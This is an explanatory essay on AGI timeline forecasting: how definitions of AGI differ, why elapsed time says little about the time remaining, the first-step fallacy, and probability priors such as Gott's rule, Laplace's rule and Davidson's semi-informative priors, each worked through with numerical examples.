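# What elapsed time and past predictions can tell us about when machines will match human intelligence

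## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Several companies are trying to build one, and many people inside and outside the field have tried to predict when one will exist. Researchers call such a forecast a timeline, whether it gives a single date or probabilities over many years. Some timelines are based on close study of the technology, while others are based on little more than how much time has passed. People have drawn two opposite conclusions from the passage of time.

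Serious work on AI began in 1956, with a workshop at Dartmouth College in the United States. Some people argue that AGI must be near because we are closer to it now than we were fifty years ago. Others look at the same seventy years and argue that earlier generations were wrong to think AGI was near, so people who expect it soon today are also wrong and it must be far off. Complaints about such predictions are familiar in the press. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) noted that technology leaders were promising great advances within a few years, just as they had two years before, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Axios also granted that the industry had made steady progress. Its complaint was about the promises, which is a much weaker claim than saying that AGI is far away.

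Neither argument contains any facts about how AI systems work. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) found a similar pattern in the wider debate between people who think AI will inevitably transform society and people who doubt it. They concluded that the two sides disagree more about the history and future of technological change than about the technology itself. That debate is about whether AGI will transform society, not when it will arrive, but one of the disagreements they identify, over the long-run path of technological development, also underlies both everyday arguments.

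A journey of unknown length helps to distinguish the arguments. A woman is walking to a town without a map or signposts. Her elapsed time is seven hours, her progress is 20 kilometres and her current speed is 4 kilometres an hour, but she does not know the remaining distance. At that speed, she will arrive in half an hour if the town is 22 kilometres from her starting point, but she has 45 hours of walking left if it is 200 kilometres from there. She is closer than she was at the start in both cases, so she cannot tell from being closer which case she is in.

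To get the remaining time, she has to divide the remaining distance by her speed, and the answer is right only if her speed stays the same. It has already changed, since she averaged under 3 kilometres an hour over the whole seven hours. Suppose also that a companion told her after two hours, after four and again after six that the town was just over the next hill. She has good reason to stop asking him, but his mistakes don't affect how far away the town is, and she has covered some ground since each of them.

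With AI, only the elapsed time is easy to measure. Progress has no agreed unit like the kilometre. People dispute its speed, and what a person assumes about speed can almost determine the forecast by itself. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose views Fisher and Severini describe, accepts that any one technology speeds up and then levels off, but he holds that each new technology builds on the last and improves faster, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Someone who expects the levelling off but no successor technology will forecast a much longer wait from the same history.

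One way to describe the remaining distance to AGI is to list what is missing. The essay *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* names six problems, including continual learning (going on learning after the initial training), reliability and generalization, and says AGI will take as long as solving all of them. That time is hard to predict, as the essay admits, and the list itself is open to challenge. According to the essay, large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, have made no progress on any of the six. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports how a 2026 model did on a test built around unfamiliar problems, credits that model with meaningful progress towards generalization. Informed observers can therefore disagree about whether the remaining distance has shrunk at all.

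### What counts as arriving

Forecasters often mean different things by AGI. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, defines it as a computer program, or a set of them, that can match any human at virtually any cognitive task without costing more than the human would. A collection of narrower programs working together would qualify. The cost condition matters because a laboratory might build a machine that can do the work years before anyone can afford to run it in place of a person.

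OpenAI's charter has a different target, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This target replaces "virtually any" with "most", requires systems to do better than humans rather than just as well, and measures them on work that people pay for.

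Surveys of researchers tend to avoid the term AGI and ask about HLMI, which stands for "high-level machine intelligence" in most of them and "human-level machine intelligence" in some. Müller and Bostrom coined it for the survey reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a text from the previous decade that was recently posted. They wanted a new term because the existing ones, including AGI, would have tied their questionnaire to particular groups and opinions. They defined HLMI as any machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained whether "most" meant most of the professions that exist or the professions that most people work in.

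Later surveys kept the term HLMI but gave it a definition that the researchers themselves call more demanding. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The full wording, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces, tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI in this sense could therefore exist while nearly everyone still had a job.

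Suppose a system could do any desk job as well as the best person in it, but cost twice that person's wage to run and could not do manual work such as unblocking a drain. Davidson would not count it as AGI, because it costs too much. It is not HLMI as the later surveys define it, because it costs too much and cannot do manual work. It probably qualifies as AGI under OpenAI's charter, provided that desk work makes up most of the work people pay for. Whether it meets Müller and Bostrom's definition depends on the word they regretted leaving vague. Four forecasters, each using a different one of these definitions, could therefore agree on every detail of the coming decades, including the year this system appears, and still give different dates for "human-level AI".

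The common meaning of AGI has also shifted over time, first to an easier target and then to a harder one. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak is often credited with a test in which a machine must walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, and AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. More recently, Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that many people have begun using the term for intelligence well above the human level. Some scholars reject the target altogether. The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that general intelligence does not exist in humans or machines, because different problems call for different abilities, some of which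 interfere with each other.

### The dispute of 2026 over whether AGI already exists

In 2026 these differences of definition led to an open argument about whether machines have already matched human intelligence. In February, four academics argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), that current large language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they require breadth across many domains and strong performance within them. They do not require perfection or mastery of every task, which no human has, or a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They set out three levels of evidence: adequate conversation, expert performance such as gold medals at academic olympiads, and revolutionary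 discovery. In their view, leading models have reached the first two levels, and hardly any humans reach the third.

The argument is hard to dismiss if the question is whether machines meet the standard we apply to one another. The comparison with people has a weak point, though. We infer a person's general ability from a few performances because we know which abilities tend to occur together in people, and the same abilities may not occur together in a machine that was built and trained quite differently. In any case, AGI as Chen and colleagues define it requires far less than HLMI. Someone could accept the comment's whole argument and still think that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers are decades away.

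The dispute intensified in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that "in some ways" we are in the AGI era now. He also called AGI a "blurry thing" and left open whether the model that crosses most people's threshold was the previous one, Astra or the next. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, said without qualification that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined both statements and found that neither man had given a definition or a test. It added that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

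ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, was more careful. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC Prize's newest test under one of two set-ups. ARC Prize called this a major milestone, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned when it launched the test that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it pointed out that the test consists of small closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike the real world. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop as saying that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

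Others define AGI differently. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, sets a deliberately narrow standard, the level of most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. It judges the model "almost" there, with gaps that are hard to describe. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Depending partly on the definition, "AGI is near" may be true, far too hopeful, or false because AGI is already here, so a forecast can only be judged by the definition its maker used.

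### The vocabulary of forecasting

A builder's record can illustrate most of the probability terms that recur in this debate. Suppose a builder has fitted fifty kitchens and finished thirty of them late. A base rate is how often something happened in a group of similar past cases, so the base rate of lateness here is 30 in 50, or 60 per cent. A customer who knows nothing else about her kitchen can reasonably start from a 60 per cent chance that it will be late. That is her prior, the probability she holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account.

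Then the builder lifts the floor and finds rot. His records show rot in fifteen of the thirty late kitchens and in two of the twenty punctual ones. Fifteen of the seventeen kitchens with rot were therefore late, so the customer should raise her figure from 60 to about 88 per cent. Her prior of 60 per cent was still the right starting point before he found the rot.

The reference class is the group of past cases that supplies the base rate, and someone has to choose it. The customer's house is old, and nine of the ten kitchens the builder fitted in old houses were late, so she could have started from 90 per cent instead of 60. The smaller class resembles her case more closely but rests on only ten jobs. The choice is much harder for AGI, because no one can point to fifty earlier inventions of the same sort. Davidson considers classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific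 field is openly trying to build, and developments that transformed work and society. AGI could belong to either, and he says that picking classes and relating them to AGI takes highly subjective judgement.

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 days is well calibrated at that level if it rains on about 70 of them, but not if it rains on only 40. A single day is very little evidence either way, because about three in ten of these days should be dry even if she is well calibrated.

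An old prediction of AGI can fail in two ways that people often confuse. A forecast is too early if its date has passed and the event has not happened. (Writers often call such a forecast "optimistic", which does not necessarily mean that the forecaster looked forward to the event.) A forecast is overconfident if the forecaster claimed more certainty than the evidence allowed, whether its date was too early or too late.

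Three imaginary forecasters writing in 1980 illustrate how a prediction can be too early, overconfident, or both. All three use AGI to mean something that plainly does not exist yet. Anna gave a 50% chance that AGI would exist by 2010 and spread the other 50% over the following century. Her date was too early, but she had given even odds of that, so nothing in her forecast shows overconfidence. Boris said that AGI could not possibly arrive before 2300. His forecast was not too early, but it was overconfident even if AGI never comes, because nothing known in 1980 could justify certainty about the next three centuries. Clara was certain that AGI would arrive in 2000, so she was both too early and overconfident.

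A list of predicted dates that passed without AGI is therefore evidence that forecasters were too early. It doesn't show whether they were also overconfident, because it leaves out how sure they said they were. If ten people like Anna each gave even odds that a different, unrelated invention would arrive by a certain date, they should expect about five of those dates to pass without the invention, even if they were perfectly calibrated. A reader who concludes from the list alone that AGI is certainly far off has taken Boris's position.

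## Why time already spent does not reveal time remaining

The claim that we are closer to AGI than we were fifty years ago is true for every possible future arrival date, because the remaining time is always fifty years shorter in 2026 than it was in 1976. If AGI arrives in 2031, the wait has shrunk from 55 years to 5. If it arrives in 2526, the wait has shrunk from 550 years to 500. By the same reasoning, people in 1500 were closer to AGI than people in 1450. The claim assumes that AGI will arrive one day, but it gives no further information about when.

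Forecasters measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if a rival hypothesis is true. In the builder's records, rot was five times as common in late kitchens as in those finished on time. Finding rot therefore had a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of lateness and multiplied the customer's odds of a late kitchen by five, from 3:2 to 15:2.

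The claim that we are closer to AGI than we were in 1976 has probability 1 whether AGI is 5 years away or 500, so the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is 1. Someone who thought 500 years three times as probable as 5 should still think so after hearing the claim.

Perhaps the claim persuades people because they mistake "closer" for "close". Fifty years is 91 per cent of a 55-year wait but 9 per cent of a 550-year wait, and nobody can tell which percentage applies without knowing how long the whole wait will be.

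### What the absence of AGI does tell us

AGI has not arrived in the seventy years since 1956, which rules out the earlier arrival dates. A forecaster who began with some probability on arrival before 1980 has to move that probability to later dates. How this changes her expected wait depends on how she had spread the rest of her probability.

Expected remaining time is the average of all the waits that are still possible, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose T, the time at which AGI arrives, and t, the time elapsed so far, are now both counted in years from the start of the work. If AGI has not arrived after t years, the expected remaining time is the average of T − t over the cases in which T is greater than t. If S(u) is the prior probability that AGI has not arrived after u years, this average equals the area under the curve S beyond t, divided by S(t). Three simple priors, with numbers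 chosen only for illustration, give quite different answers.

Suppose first that the forecaster spreads her probability evenly over the years from 0 to 100. At the start she expects to wait 50 years. If 50 years pass without AGI, her probability is now spread evenly over years 50 to 100, so she expects to wait another 25. After t years without AGI, she expects to wait another (100 − t)/2 years. The expected wait for a parcel that is certain to arrive by Friday shrinks in the same way.

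Under an exponential prior with a mean of 50 years, the probability S(t) that AGI takes more than t years is e^(−t/50). If AGI has not yet arrived, the chance that it arrives in the coming year is about 2 per cent however long the wait has been, just as a radioactive atom's chance of decaying does not depend on its age. After t years without AGI, the probability of waiting at least s more years is e^(−(t+s)/50) / e^(−t/50) = e^(−s/50). This does not depend on t, so the expected remaining time is 50 years at the start, after 50 years and after 500.

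With a Pareto prior of exponent 2, the probability that AGI has still not arrived after t years is proportional to 1/t², once a short minimum period has passed. If AGI has not arrived by year t, the probability that it still has not arrived by a later year u is (t/u)². The area under that curve from t onwards is t, so the expected remaining time equals the time already spent. After 50 years without AGI, the expected wait is another 50 years, and after 70 years it is another 70.

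| Prior | Expected wait after 50 years | Expected wait after 70 years | Chance of arrival within 10 years, after 50 years | Chance of arrival within 10 years, after 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 100 years | 25 years | 15 years | 20% | 33% |
| Exponential, mean 50 years | 50 years | 50 years | 18% | 18% |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 50 years | 70 years | 31% | 23% |

The expected date of AGI moves later under all three priors as years pass without it. Each year of waiting delays the date by half a year under the uniform prior, one year under the exponential and two years under the Pareto. After another twenty years without AGI, the expected remaining wait would therefore be ten years shorter under the uniform prior, unchanged under the exponential and twenty years longer under the Pareto.

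AGI can also have a good chance of arriving soon even when the expected wait is long. After 50 years, the Pareto prior gives a higher chance of AGI within the next decade than either of the other priors. Half of its remaining probability falls within about the next 21 years, but a small chance of very long waits raises the average wait to 50 years.

None of these priors is obviously right for AGI. The uniform prior would make AGI certain by 2056, and nobody has grounds for such a deadline. The exponential prior implies that success is no more likely next year than it was in 1957, despite seventy years of research. The Pareto pattern can come from not knowing how hard the problem is, which fairly describes our situation.

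Years without success can increase the expected wait. Suppose a goal is either easy, with a 10 per cent chance of success each year, or hard, with a 1 per cent chance, and a forecaster considers the two equally likely. The expected wait is 10 years for an easy goal and 100 for a hard one, so she starts with an average of 55. Fifty years then pass without success. The probability of such a long run of failure was about 0.5 per cent if the goal was easy and about 60 per cent if it was hard. She should now be more than 99 per cent sure that the goal is hard, and expect to wait about 99 more years. Her estimate has grown because she has learned more about the goal's difficulty, which has not changed.

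Research can also build on itself, though, and more people and money can go into it. Each of these raises the yearly chance of success and so shortens the expected wait. Whether that outweighs the evidence that the problem is hard depends on what researchers have achieved, which elapsed time does not show.

This arithmetic also applies to the complaint that AGI is always the same number of years away. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* treats an unchanging forecast as some evidence that forecasters are ignoring new information, but weaker evidence than it seems, because some reasonable priors give the same expected wait after time has passed. Someone with the exponential prior could have said "about fifty years" in 1976 and could say it again today without being mistaken either time. Forecasters have also applied to AGI a Pareto curve and Laplace's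 rule, a formula for the chance of something that has not happened yet, but both need further assumptions.

### Progress that may not lead to the goal

People who say we are closer often mean that machines can do things they could not do before, not only that time has passed. This is a better argument, but it is also incomplete, as researchers in machine translation discovered early.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in his *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959) that it was unreasonable to aim for high-quality translation without human help. A year later, in a passage that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he explained why many of his colleagues had thought otherwise. They had solved many problems in the first year, which gave them a strong feeling that a working system was "just around the corner". But those were the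 simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard.

Counting solved problems can give a badly wrong estimate of the time remaining when the hardest problems are left until last. Suppose a project consists of a hundred problems. The team solves ninety in the first year and then needs two years for each of the other ten, one after another. At the end of the first year it has solved 90 per cent of the problems but used less than 5 per cent of the time. Bar-Hillel argued more generally that going from not being able to do something to doing it badly is usually a much shorter distance than going from doing it badly to doing it well. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) credits him with the name for this mistake, the first-step fallacy.

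Bar-Hillel made a similar objection to AI in person. John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1960) proposed a program that would draw everyday conclusions from statements in a formal language. In McCarthy's example, the program would deduce that a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport should walk to his car and drive. Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with millions of facts in its memory would pick out the relevant ones. He also asked whether a taxi might be cheaper, and why the deduction didn't take the time of the flight into account. He thought the gap between the general proposal and even this simple case was so enormous that he doubted McCarthy had taken the first step across it.

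McCarthy agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but replied that the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties and that solving them would make it easy to add complexity. I think the main disagreement is over where the hard part lies. Solving the small example is most of the work if the hard part is already there, but may be hardly any of it if the hard part appears only when the example grows.

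Dreyfus applied the objection to AI as a whole. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of an early collection of AI papers, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, Dreyfus wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward a flight to the moon. At twenty metres up, the man has covered about one twenty-millionth of the distance, and he could report a steady rate of climb until he reached the top of the tree. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, Dreyfus later described the fallacy as the claim that "we have been inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI".

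Feigenbaum and Feldman wrote that nobody had produced any evidence of an insurmountable hurdle between their programs and human intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote their passage in the voice of a fifteenth-century alchemist, who could have said the same about turning other metals into gold. His parody shows that a lack of proof that a goal is impossible doesn't mean the goal is near, but it doesn't show that AI resembles alchemy.

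Dreyfus pointed to early successes in areas such as game playing and translation, followed by a marked slowdown. Anthony Oettinger, who had built an early translation program, noted in his preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers. Slow progress could equally be normal when overcoming great difficulties on the way to success. If both hypotheses lead us to expect a slowdown, observing one is weak evidence for either.

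The fallacy is about the method, so someone can commit it even when the goal is achievable. Physicists eventually made gold from another metal, but as Dreyfus pointed out, they did it by working on the atomic nucleus, after people had given up the alchemists' methods.

### Brooks's rockets

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, developed the comparison with the moon in more detail. He compares AI research from 1956 onwards to building balloons, kites and gliders. Deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data, was the engine that made powered flight possible. Brooks expects the resulting aeroplanes to improve greatly and transform the world. But in his analogy human-level intelligence is on the moon, and no amount of work on aeroplanes will get anyone there because the trip requires rockets, which use different principles.

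Brooks then adds a second unknown. Even people who know they need a rocket have to know how strong the planet's gravity is. For planets of the same density, surface gravity is proportional to diameter. Brooks says that if the Earth were twice as wide, today's chemical rockets probably could not reach orbit, and if it were four times as wide, chemical rockets might never be enough. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have argued convincingly either way about whether chemical rockets would reach the moon, because nobody knew how the energy of chemical reactions compared with the Earth's gravity. We are in the same position with human-level intelligence, since we do not know what technology it needs.

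The analogy describes well what it is like not to know how hard a goal is, but it is much weaker as a forecast. Brooks acknowledges that he held his beliefs first and then found an analogy to fit them. He also concludes that human-level intelligence will be out of reach for "a long, long time", which doesn't follow, because if we don't know how deep the gravity well is, it could be shallow. The claim that today's methods are aeroplanes and not early rockets is what is in dispute, so it needs separate evidence.

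A reader commenting on the essay objected that the space between the Earth and the moon is empty, whereas many useful and instructive machines lie between present AI and human-level AI. The reader preferred a comparison with chemistry, where people once thought that making the molecules of living things required a special vital force, but chemists then made increasingly complicated ones step by step. The reader admitted that useful intermediate results could also mislead people into extending an approach that can't reach the goal, like building longer ladders to reach the moon.

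### When partial success did lead somewhere

Some early steps do lead to the goal. Mitchell, who criticizes first-step reasoning, still lists chess, Go and translation between hundreds of languages among the things that proved relatively easy for machines. Translation was Bar-Hillel's own example of a goal that researchers had wrongly thought was close. It is an awkward case for both sides because machines can now translate, but they use neural networks that were not developed by improving the word-by-word dictionaries of the 1950s.

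Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a simple neural network that could learn, in 1958. A 1969 book showed that it could solve only a very limited range of problems, so an observer in 1970 would have had good reason to call it a dead end. But Mitchell describes it as a rudimentary precursor of the deep networks behind the major AI advances of the 2010s. Those networks needed several layers, huge datasets, fast chips and better training methods, most of which had no counterpart in Rosenblatt's time. The perceptron was therefore a step towards systems that translate and recognise speech, but for decades almost nobody could have known it. We still don't know whether it was also a step towards AGI.

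Critics can be too quick to make the charge of first-step thinking, and a flaw in an argument is no reason to believe that its conclusion is false. In *The First-Step Fallacy*, Bergstrom and West made the charge against enthusiasts for large language models. One of their examples was the thought that such models "can't do math yet, but they will only get better". The models did get better, and they now solve research-level problems. Bergstrom and West were still right that surprising recent progress does not make further progress inevitable.

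They also gave reasons to expect a limit, including a shortage of human-written text and the damage done when models train on the output of earlier models. These reasons are more useful than the charge of fallacy because researchers can check them. To tell whether a method can reach human-level intelligence or will stall before then, we need to know something about how it works and what limits it.

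One way to find out is to make the task harder and keep the method the same. McCarthy in effect predicted in his reply to Bar-Hillel that this would work, so a program that handled the airport example but needed a new rule for every taxi and traffic jam would count against him. Another way is to see whether success in one area carries over to others that look different. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* compares a run of successes on similar tasks to a tennis player winning all four major tournaments, which is impressive but does not make us expect her to win the Tour de France. Chess programs fit this pattern because they became good by searching through moves, which had very little to do with general intelligence.

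The best evidence would be a theory that connects the method to the goal. Engineers planning a moon flight could calculate the speed a rocket had to reach and the fuel it needed, so they could learn something definite about what was left from a test flight at half that speed. AI has no accepted calculation like this for human-level intelligence. Without one, a higher score or a new ability is evidence of progress, but how much it shows about when machines will reach that level depends on a judgement about how current methods could lead there.

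### Which kinds of "closer" are informative

A claim that we are closer to AGI helps us estimate when it will arrive if the claim would be less likely to be true when AGI is far away. The simplest example is a count of known remaining steps. If engineers have put up forty of a bridge's fifty sections and add one a month, they have about ten months left. Their forecast works because the list of sections is complete, the sections are about equally hard to put up, and the pace is known.

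Completeness is the condition most likely to fail in research. Second Thoughts argues that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Engineers had to keep driverless cars in their lanes before they could discover that windblown rubbish was a problem, and they had to deal with rubbish before the cars could cover enough miles to meet fire crews. One car drove into wet concrete. By 2023, sixteen years after a promising contest for driverless cars, such cars had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel but still weren't ready for general use.

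Suppose a team has a list of ten problems and solves one a year. If the list is complete, the team needs ten years. If each solution reveals half a new problem on average, the team will have to solve 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 problems, which takes twenty years. If every ten solutions reveal nine new problems on average, it needs a hundred years. If each solution reveals one new problem on average, the list doesn't tend to get shorter, even though the team makes progress every year. It is therefore worth recording how fast new problems appear as well as how fast the team solves them.

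There is no agreed list of the steps to AGI, but even a partial list can help estimate the time remaining if people write it down in advance and do not quietly change it. A steady rise in the difficulty of the tasks that machines complete can also help, if there is some reason to think that the trend leads to AGI.

Suppose researchers had agreed on six abilities that machines lacked, and machines acquired three of them within two years. A forecaster might give this a 60 per cent chance if AGI was 5 years away and a 10 per cent chance if it was 500 years away. The likelihood ratio would be 6, so someone who had thought the distant date three times as probable as the near one should now think the near one twice as probable. Other people could dispute both percentages, which are matters of judgement, but they would be arguing about what machines have learned to do and what they still lack.

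## Forecasts that use only years and effort spent

Some forecasters have tried to estimate the probability of AGI arriving without looking at what machines can do. They start from how long people have been trying to build it, and some also count researchers and computing power. Elapsed time gives no forecast without a prior, so each method must choose one, and that choice explains most of the difference between their results.

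### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) tried to use almost no assumptions. He began with the Copernican principle from astronomy, that we are probably in an ordinary place in the universe because there are many ordinary places and few special ones. He argued that the same is true of moments in time. If we observe something at an ordinary moment, the fraction f of its lifetime that has already passed is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

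There is then a 95 per cent chance that f lies between 0.025 and 0.975. The future is (1 − f)/f times as long as the past, which is 1/39 when f is 0.975 and 39 when f is 0.025. We can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the thing will last for another 1/39 to 39 times as long as it has lasted so far. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, Gott used this kind of reasoning to estimate that our species will have a total lifetime of 0.2 million to 8 million years.

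The search for AGI has lasted 70 years, so the rule predicts that it will last about 1.8 to 2,730 more years, ending between 2028 and 4756. Few opinions about AGI fall outside that interval. The rule also puts the chance that the search lasts more than x further years at 70/(70 + x), which gives an even chance that it lasts at least another 70 years and a 12.5 per cent chance that it ends within ten. The rule only predicts when the search will end, which could also happen because people give up.

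The rule has passed some tests. In 1993 three mathematicians used it on Britain's Conservative government, which had been in power for 14 years, and predicted that it would last another 4.3 months to 546 years. According to New Scientist, the party lost power three and a half years later. Gott followed the 313 world leaders who were in office on one day in May 1993, and his intervals were right for 94.55 per cent of them, with one case still undecided. But Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, found only "a grain of truth" in the rule and denied that it had the universal predictive power Gott claimed.

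Both findings can be correct. The rule does well across all the leaders in office on a given day, because some have just started and others have nearly finished. It does badly for a president who took office yesterday, since it gives her a 97.5 per cent chance of leaving office within 39 days. *Longevity of the human spaceflight program* (Gott, 2007) states that the rule applies only if the moment of observation is not special, and the day after an inauguration is special. But we only know this because we know how long presidents usually serve, and the rule was supposed to work without such knowledge. Someone who applied it to AI in 1957, one year after the Dartmouth workshop, would have been 97.5 per cent sure that the search would be over by 1996.

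The answer also depends on whether we count years or research. If the number of AI researchers grows by 11 per cent a year, the total amount of research ever done doubles about every seven years. If today is an ordinary point in the total research, rather than in the total years, there is an even chance that the search ends within one more doubling, which takes about seven years instead of 70. The Copernican principle doesn't determine which measure to use.

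### Forecasting when the path becomes clear

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, forecast a different event, the point when we will have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs. *New Paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes their comparison of AI to an aircraft, in which they predict when it "will start taxiing to the runway", not when it will take off.

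One reason for this change is that some events give plenty of warning. Davidson's example is a large civilization on Mars. We can rule one out for next year because we would already see the preparations, but a formula based only on years of effort would still give it some probability. It makes more sense to apply such a formula to the first clear signs, which could appear with little warning. The drawback is that there is no agreed test for "a clear path", so well-informed people could disagree about whether we already have one.

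Fallenstein and Mennen used a Pareto distribution for the time until taxiing begins. One of their three justifications was dimensional analysis. If the time already spent is the only length of time we have to go on, the chance that the wait will double should be the same after 10 years as after 100. If this holds for every multiple, the distribution has to be a Pareto. Another justification was the Pareto's connection with stable distributions, which describe the sum of many independent delays, a few of which may be enormous.

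Their third justification was Laplace's rule, applied to a process with an unknown rate. If success has a constant yearly rate r, the chance of waiting longer than t years is e^(−rt). A forecaster who doesn't know r has to average this chance over the possible rates. If she gives each rate a weight of b·e^(−br), where b is a number of years, the average is b/(b + t). For large t this falls in proportion to 1/t, as a Pareto curve with an exponent of 1 does.

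The choice of distribution can affect whether it makes sense to prepare for AGI this decade. MIRI reports that Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that a Pareto distribution should make us put much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median would. Gott's formula, also a Pareto curve, has a median of 70 years and gives a 12.5 per cent chance of success in the next ten. A bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years gives about a 0.1 per cent chance over the same ten years.

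### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown probability of success, p, and expressed complete ignorance by making every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. In 2021, Davidson applied the same approach to AGI, counting each year since 1956 as a failed trial.

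The rule takes a few steps to derive. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, this chance is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that the next trial fails after n failures, (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance that it succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

Davidson counted 64 failed years by 2020, so the rule gave AGI a 1 in 66 chance in the following year. The chance of sixteen more failed years was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, or 80 per cent, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was 20 per cent. After 70 failed years, the same calculation gives 12.3 per cent for the next ten. Gott's rule gives 12.5 per cent, which is very close because under both rules a search has about an even chance of going on for as long again as it already has.

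Davidson rejected the 20 per cent because the rule gives implausibly high probabilities when applied from 1956. With no failures yet, it gives a 1 in 2 chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91 per cent chance (1 − 1/11) within the first ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast, and people knew this in 1956. A forecaster who starts with far too high a probability will still have too high a probability after accounting for the failures.

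The early forecasts also depend on the length of a trial. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 91 per cent with one-year trials, 83 per cent with two-year trials and 99 per cent with one-month trials. Some readers defended the rule by replying that trial length stops mattering after enough failures, and by 2020 monthly and yearly trials did both give about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson agreed, but he thought the rule must be flawed because it gives the first trial a 50 per cent chance however long the trial lasts.

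He illustrates the general problem with a building that has stood for a month. Someone using Laplace's rule would guess that it will stand for about another month. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* objects that we should use what we know about other buildings, and that the guess would be reasonable if we had never seen a building before. This seems right, but it doesn't justify using the rule for AGI, because even though we have never seen AGI, we have seen plenty of attempts to build difficult things.

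### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept the idea of an unknown chance of success per trial and let the forecaster choose four inputs. She chooses when to start counting failures (Davidson usually uses 1956) and what counts as a trial, such as a calendar year. She also chooses the probability that the first trial succeeds, written as 1/N, and the number of "virtual successes", v, which controls how quickly failures lower her estimate of the chance of success.

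Virtual successes are easiest to understand as imaginary evidence. Laplace's formula is the one we would get by pretending that we had already seen one success and one failure before the first real trial. Davidson's forecaster pretends to have seen v successes in vN trials, so that successes make up 1/N of the total. After n real failures she has v successes in vN + n trials. Her probability that the next trial succeeds, E(p), is v/(vN + n), which is the same as

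E(p) = 1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report, explains that a larger v means less uncertainty about how hard AGI is. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 1 in 100 chance of AGI per year, and 50 years pass without it. Her estimate drops to 1 in 600 if v is 0.1, 1 in 150 if v is 1, and 1 in 105 if v is 10. Davidson found the first drop too large and the last too small, and settled on values of v between 0.5 and 1.

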